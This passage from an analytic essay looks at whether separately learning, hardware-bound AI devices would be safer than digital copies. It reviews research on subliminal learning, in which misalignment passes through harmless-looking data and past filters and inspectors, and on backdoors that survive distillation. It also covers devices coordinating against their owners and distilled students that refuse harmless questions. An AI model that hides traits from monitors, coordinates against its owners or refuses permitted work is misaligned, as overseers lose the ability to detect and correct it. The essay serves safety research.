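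Devices that learn separately might also be less inclined to cooperate, since they could learn different goals. Limited communication does not guarantee this benefit, because a few messages are enough to propose a bargain, and devices with different goals can still benefit from the same action.

An owner who wanted to prevent coordination would therefore have to control which devices can exchange messages. Slowing the exchange would not help much. A limit of 10 bits per second on each device, Zheng and Meister's estimate of the rate at which people act, would prevent almost all teaching between machines but still let a device send a 100-bit sentence every ten seconds.

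### Which risks depend on speed

The critic in OhmyNews separates the technical question of how digital copies learn from the fear that AI will overtake people, manipulate them and escape their control, though the critic sees the two as connected. This separation is useful here because only some of the feared outcomes depend on how fast AI systems pool what they learn.

| Risk | What slow pooling changes |
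|---|---|
| A system surpasses people by combining the experience of thousands of others | Delays it, possibly by years |
| A single dangerous skill spreads to every device | Delays it by weeks |
| One faulty update changes every system | Nothing by itself; separate weights prevent it, unless the devices share a teacher |
| Someone steals or publishes the weights | Nothing; the protection comes from weights that do not work elsewhere |
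| A person misuses one capable device | Nothing |
| One device pursues goals that its owner did not intend | Nothing, once the device is capable enough |
| Many devices coordinate against their owners | Very little, since plans are short |

The times in the first two rows come from the model, using r = 0.1 and a subject that takes a month to learn. Faster devices or better teaching would shorten them.

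Hinton's main worry belongs in the first row, but in the lecture abstract published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, he bases it on the advantages of backpropagation as well as on weight sharing. If he is right about both, hardware-bound AI would be slower to reach that level even if its devices could share perfectly. A better learning rule for analog chips would then remove part of the delay, even if the devices communicated as before.

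Slow sharing can postpone what the first row of the table describes only if hardware-bound AI also replaces digital AI at the frontier. A company that used hardware-bound devices while its competitors used digital systems would fall behind them in pooled knowledge, and the competitors would advance as fast as before. Companies at the frontier therefore have a strong reason to keep the faster method.

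## Whether a narrower channel filters out or hides unwanted traits

According to the third step of the safety argument, a narrow channel slows sharing and is easier for people to watch, so an owner could notice when one device is teaching another something dangerous and stop it. This works only if an inspector can understand what passes between the devices and can tell from it what the student will learn.

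### What an inspector can read

Teaching through language is much easier to monitor than sharing weight changes. Nobody can tell from a list of weight changes which text caused them or what they will do. If a device instead sends a sentence about the date format on American invoices, an inspector can read it and compare it with an invoice.

But there may be far too much text to read. If the 400,000 answers that Thinking Machines Lab used to train its student averaged 1,000 tokens, they would total about 300 million words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need ten years to read them all. Owners would have to read samples and leave the rest to a program that filters out suspicious text.

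Soft labels are harder to judge. Suppose a teacher gives the word "bear" a probability of 0.004 after "On the trail we saw a". An inspector can read the number but cannot tell whether 0.002 would have been more normal. In on-policy distillation, the text an inspector could read is the student's own writing rather than the teacher's.

| Channel | What passes between devices | Can a person read it? |
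|---|---|---|
| Explanations | sentences | yes |
| Written answers (hard labels) | text or chosen classes | yes |
| Demonstrations | recorded actions | mostly, by watching them |
| Soft labels | probabilities of many words at each position | only the numbers, not their meaning |
| On-policy distillation | scores for the student's own text | the text, but not the scores |
| Weight sharing | changes to every weight | no |

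The channels that people can read are also slow. The rough estimates in the previous section suggest that written answers hardly speed up learning, so an owner who wanted faster teaching would have to accept messages that no person can check. The two halves of the third step are therefore in tension.

### How a trait passes through unrelated data

Even readable text may not show what a student will learn from it. In hidden trait transfer, a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that do not mention it. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 under the name subliminal learning. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, follow the same procedure:

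1. Researchers give a copy of a language model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls.
2. They ask this teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. They discard every answer that is not a plain list of numbers.
4. They train an unmodified copy of the original model on the remaining lists.
5. They ask this student for its favorite animal.

The student names owls more often than before, although it trained only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher could also pass on misalignment (a general tendency towards harmful or dishonest answers) through numbers, computer code and written reasoning.

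A toy network shows how this can happen. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Both weights start at 1. A question about favorite animals produces the inputs 1 and 0, and a request for numbers produces 1 and 1. Suppose training the teacher to like owls raises its first weight to 1.2. Its output for the animal question rises from 1 to 1.2, but its output for the number request also rises, from 2 to 2.2.

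A student that starts with both weights at 1 now trains only on the number request. Its output has to rise by 0.2, and because the two inputs are equal, training raises both weights to 1.1. Its output for the animal question is then 1.1, so it has picked up half of the teacher's shift without training on that question. A student whose weights are connected differently might produce numbers using weights that don't affect the animal question. It could then match the teacher's numbers exactly without changing its favorite animal.

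Cloud and colleagues gave a general argument, as summarized by Tang and colleagues, that under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same initial weights in a direction aligned with the teacher. Cloud and colleagues also tried to pass traits between models with different initial weights and failed. Together, the argument and the failures suggested that hidden trait transfer needs a shared starting point. But the argument shows only that a shared start helps, and does not rule out transfer by some other route.

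Hadley and Gultepe hold that the shared start is required, and they tested what carries the signal. A teacher that loves cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, a meaningful association that a model with different wiring could also pick up. Or accidental connections among the teacher's weights might shift its numbers in ways that only a model with the same connections could decode. They added random noise to a model's weights, which should drown out meaningful associations and add accidental ones, and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Meta's Llama, which suggests that accidental connections matter a great deal.

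The noise resembles the quirks of analog hardware, except that each hardware-bound device would have its own quirks. If accidental connections carried the whole signal, a trait encoded in device A's quirks would not transfer to device B, so the differences that prevent copying would also block hidden traits. Hadley and Gultepe's noise test cannot show whether this would happen, because teacher and student always had the same noise.

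### What happens without a shared start

Tang and colleagues tested this directly with Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights. Its versions can share only their initial weights, only the order in which they processed their training text, or neither. Each teacher learned to favor an animal from 50 sentences such as "My favorite animal is the [animal]". It then wrote number lists, and each student trained on 10,000 of them. Control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

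The test measured how much more probability a student gave the animal after sentences like those than its control did. Tang and colleagues repeated it with many training settings and counted the runs in which the student gave the animal more probability than every control did. Gains are in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain among those runs | Largest gain |
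|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia-160M model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million weights) | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Without a shared start, transfer was usually weak or absent, but it was not just chance. Among pairs that differed in both initial weights and data order, 5,010 runs beat every control. If the teacher's preference had made no difference, there would have been only a 5% chance of more than 586 such runs. The medians leave out all the runs that failed, so the typical gain was smaller than they suggest. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after very long training, which also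 made the students somewhat worse at language, so a normal run might pass on less.

Shared initial weights may also matter less in some models than in others. Tang and colleagues ran a similar test with versions of OLMo, a model with a billion weights. When the training text differed, 37% of runs beat every control, whether or not the initial weights were the same. When the text was the same but the initial weights differed, 48% did. Similar training text seems to have given those models some common associations that did not depend on their initial weights.

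Soft labels passed the preference between different models much more reliably. The student wrote continuations of ordinary text, a filter removed references to the teacher's preferred animal, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next word. Students gave that animal more probability than their controls did whether or not the initial weights, data order or training text matched, and pairs of the same model had no consistent advantage. Among larger models and other families, the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of those pairs, the teacher from a different model passed on more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own base model.

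Soft labels can probably carry a preference from one model to a different one because they express it fairly directly. The bear-loving teacher put words related to bears among its ten most likely next words more than 100 times as often as the original model did, even though the text never mentioned bears. When Tang and colleagues removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss, transfer within the same model fell sharply but did not stop. Between two sizes of Pythia, transfer in one direction almost disappeared. An owner could therefore block a preference for bears by deleting animal names from the soft labels, but only after guessing that animals were the problem. There is no similar list of words to delete for a tendency to give dangerous advice.

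Other evidence points to weak transfer between different models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million number lists from a Qwen model instructed to love cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the setting. The Llama student named them in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting was run only once, though smaller runs showed the same gap.

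*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both sides of the dispute. A steering vector is a list of numbers that pushes a model towards a trait when researchers add it to the model's internal activity. The paper finds that a steering vector for a trait reliably helps a model predict text that the same model wrote with that trait, but helps less reliably with another model's text. Several models share part of the vector, while the rest is specific to one model.

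The dispute is therefore mostly about whether "required" means that a shared starting point makes transfer strong or that nothing transfers without one. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) still repeats the claim of Cloud and colleagues that a student with a different base model does not learn the trait. Given the table above, that claim is a good rule of thumb for number lists but does not hold in general.

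Two hardware-bound devices with different wiring would probably be closest to the lower rows of that table, so written lessons should carry few hidden traits between them. Soft labels would protect much less against such traits. Devices from one factory that trained on the same text might be more alike and pass on more. None of these studies used analog hardware, so all of this is extrapolated from digital models, most of them tiny and most tested on favorite animals.

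### Harmful tendencies in harmless answers

A preference for a favorite animal is harmless, so researchers have also studied misalignment. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained Llama models with 8 billion weights to give bad advice or criticism about medicine or sports. These teachers gave misaligned answers to 83.3% of test questions, compared with 6.7% for the original model. Copies of the original model then learned from the teachers by three methods, using either everyday prompts on 29 topics or mathematics problems. For the first and third rows of the table, a second AI model checked the answers to the everyday prompts and removed any that looked misaligned before the students trained on the rest.

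| What the student learned from | Misaligned answers after everyday prompts | Misaligned answers after mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's written answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| The teacher's scores for the student's own text | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| The teacher's soft labels for its own answers | 71.5% | 31.8% |

In a further test, Askin and colleagues also screened the student's own text during on-policy distillation and kept 80% to 85% of it. After three rounds of training, the student was as misaligned as without the screening, so the teacher was not just encouraging a few bad answers that the student already gave.

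An inspector reading the training answers would also have learned little about which kind of harm would pass to the student. Askin and colleagues misaligned one teacher on medical tutoring and another on summaries of sports texts, then had each teach students from its own answers or the other's. Students of the medical teacher went wrong on 65% of medical tutoring questions after training on its own answers and 62% after training on the sports model's answers, compared with 5% to 9% for students of the sports teacher.

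Teacher and student shared a base model in all of these experiments, which made transfer easier. Tang and Yen (2026) removed that advantage in *Imprinting*. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B as teachers, one to accept risks to people when its objective required it and the other to avoid them. In test scenarios that set a business goal against someone's safety, the harm-accepting teacher chose the safe option 24.9% of the time and the harm-avoiding teacher 56.3%. The two teachers scored almost the same on knowledge tests.

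Both teachers then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once. The students came from different base models, including IBM's Granite. The Granite student chose the safe option 28.1% of the time after training on the harm-accepting teacher's correct answers, and 51.5% of the time after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's. A smaller, older Qwen model showed a similar gap, 31.0% against 58.7%. The transfer also worked when the teacher only scored the students' own text, with smaller gaps of 9 and 7 points.

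The effect was weaker with teachers built from a Mistral model, and the Granite students hardly differed from one another. The students also did not change consistently in how often they refused openly harmful requests. The specific tendency that Tang and Yen had trained into the teacher passed to the students most reliably.

They tried three remedies. Removing divergence tokens, the roughly 2% of positions where the two teachers would have chosen different next words, cut the gap from 23.5 to 9.5 points for Granite and from 27.7 to 19.6 for Qwen. Removing the same number of random positions did not help. Having another model paraphrase the answers changed the size of the gap but never closed it. Further training on pairs of better and worse responses made the students safer overall, but Granite still chose the safe option less often after learning from a teacher that accepted harm (65.5%)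 than after learning from the original Qwen3 model (72.5%).

The remedy that worked best would be difficult to use with hardware-bound AI because, like the Delta-OPD method in the chains of teachers, it needs a second version of the teacher, in this case to find the divergence tokens. Simpler monitoring has the same problem. In Pythia, Tang and colleagues found that number lists that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference. A program could therefore in principle detect the trait by counting numbers, but it would need to know how often the teacher used each number before the teacher acquired the trait.

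A safe model can also become misaligned by teaching itself. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes repeatedly training a model on its own answers. Randomly chosen harmless prompts had no bad effect, but the model became steadily more misaligned when a selection procedure picked harmless prompts for that purpose, even though a safety filter had approved them. The procedure used an already misaligned model as a guide, so this is unlikely to happen by accident. An attacker who chose the lessons for a line of devices might be able to do it on purpose, and each lesson would look innocent to a reader.

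### What a fresh student leaves behind

A narrow channel can also filter out dangerous abilities. Developers often suppress such an ability by training a model not to show it, which is called unlearning. The ability usually remains, and a little further training on the right examples brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that a student trained from random weights on the suppressed model's outputs mostly lacks the ability.

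In one experiment, researchers trained a model of 100 million weights on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, then suppressed its Korean. The suppressed model quickly relearned the language when they trained it on Korean text. A new model distilled from the suppressed one behaved like it before this training, but relearned Korean much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never processed any. In a similar experiment, researchers suppressed multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

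Lee and colleagues showed that the weights matter as well as the behavior. They trained the bilingual model until its outputs almost perfectly matched those of a model that had learned only English, but it still relearned Korean quickly. A randomly initialized student that matched the same English-only model did not. Because the two students gave nearly the same answers, an inspector could not have told from those answers which one still had the latent ability.

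Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also developed a cheaper method called UNDO, which damages the suppressed model and repairs it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

α sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β sets how much noise to add. A larger α makes the ability harder to recover, but the repair requires more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% as much computation as training that model, and only 0.01% of the training data needed labels.

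The results were less clear with a realistic model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B to remove knowledge that could help people build weapons, with α at 0.25. The model became more resistant to relearning but scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and MMLU score. They suspect they repaired the model with too little text, only 0.015% of the size of its original training data.

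In the experiments of Stanton and colleagues, having a share of the teacher's weights helped the student. When the aim is to remove an ability, leftover weights are a problem because they preserve the suppressed ability too. A hardware-bound student starts without any of these weights, so it has the full protection and the full drawbacks of a fresh start. Before an old device trains its replacement, the owner could suppress a dangerous ability in the old device and expect little of it to survive in the new one.

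This works only if the replacement has not learned the ability elsewhere, for example in its general training. It also depends on how well the owner suppressed the ability. In the arithmetic experiment, one unlearning method left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, while another left it with 1.3%. The first teacher's student relearned the skills more easily.

Students seem to learn a teacher's tendencies more easily than abilities it doesn't display. Korean shows up mainly in Korean text, so a student whose teacher never uses it has nothing to copy. A willingness to accept harm may influence word choice in answers about chemistry, where a student can pick it up. This division is not strict. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters passed on some of that skill through answers to ordinary instructions, while a student taught by the original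 model stayed at 26.6% accuracy. Teacher and student had the same base model in that test. Tang and Yen also cite research in which backdoors, harmful behaviors set off by a secret trigger, survived distillation because their makers had designed them to.

The same filter can remove safety training, because a student that trains only on mathematics problems never sees its teacher refuse a dangerous request. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that students that already refused harmful requests became more likely to comply with them after distillation on harmless tasks. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that tests of distilled models usually check whether they kept the teacher's skills but not its safety, so developers might not notice the change.

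Distillation can make a model more likely both to stereotype and to refuse harmless questions. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared students of a reasoning model with ordinary chatbots. On harmless prompts, the students gave toxic answers only slightly more often (20.3% against 17.7%) but stereotyped answers about twice as often (10.5% against 4.9%). They also refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5% for the chatbots.

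Owners can reduce the loss by deliberately teaching safety. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes a small model with safety built into its early training that scored a larger model's answers to safety prompts. This worked best when mixed with training that preserved general ability. Without that training, the student's general score fell from 51.1% to 47.4% and its safety became less robust. Askin and colleagues found that a well-behaved teacher restored misaligned students almost to normal, even through prompts unrelated to safety. They suggest that the students' original safety training made recovery easier, so a device without such training might not recover as well.

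### One inspection or a thousand

Copying weights passes on every trait exactly, including the effects of safety training. One inspection therefore covers all the copies, but any trait it misses is in all of them too. Devices taught separately would each need their own inspection. If a thorough inspection took a week, one inspector would need about 19 years to check 1,000 of them.

An inspector can also learn more from digital weights. Amjith and colleagues developed the weight lens, a tool that translates the changes training makes to a model's weights into the words those changes favor. They trained students on number lists from teachers with 35 different traits, such as a love of cats or of the color purple, and the tool identified the trait of nearly every student. The tool needs the weight changes themselves, which an owner could not read from a hardware-bound device without access to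 its layers. Developers who distill digital models need such tools too, and their risk of hidden transfer is greater when teacher and student share a base model.

An inspector without the weights has to question the model, and can miss a problem by asking about the wrong trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a preference for one of 30 cities, animals or colors and measured how the students' preferences for all 30 changed. In 75.3% of cases, the students' preference for some other option rose more than their preference for the teacher's. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald.

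Testing the teacher is not enough either. Tang and colleagues trained some teachers to prefer bears using first-person documents and others using third-person documents. The first-person teachers had the stronger preference but passed on less of it. Some models were also good at passing on traits but poor at acquiring them, or the reverse. A safe result for one teacher-student pair would therefore not guarantee a safe result for another.

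Students of the same kind of teacher can turn out differently. Amjith and colleagues trained three students on numbers from teachers instructed to hate cats. When asked which animal they hated, one student named cats in 60% of its answers and the other two in less than 1%. When asked which animal they loved, the three together named cats in 39% of their answers, almost as often as students of a cat-loving teacher (42%). An inspector who examined one of these students would have learned little about the others.
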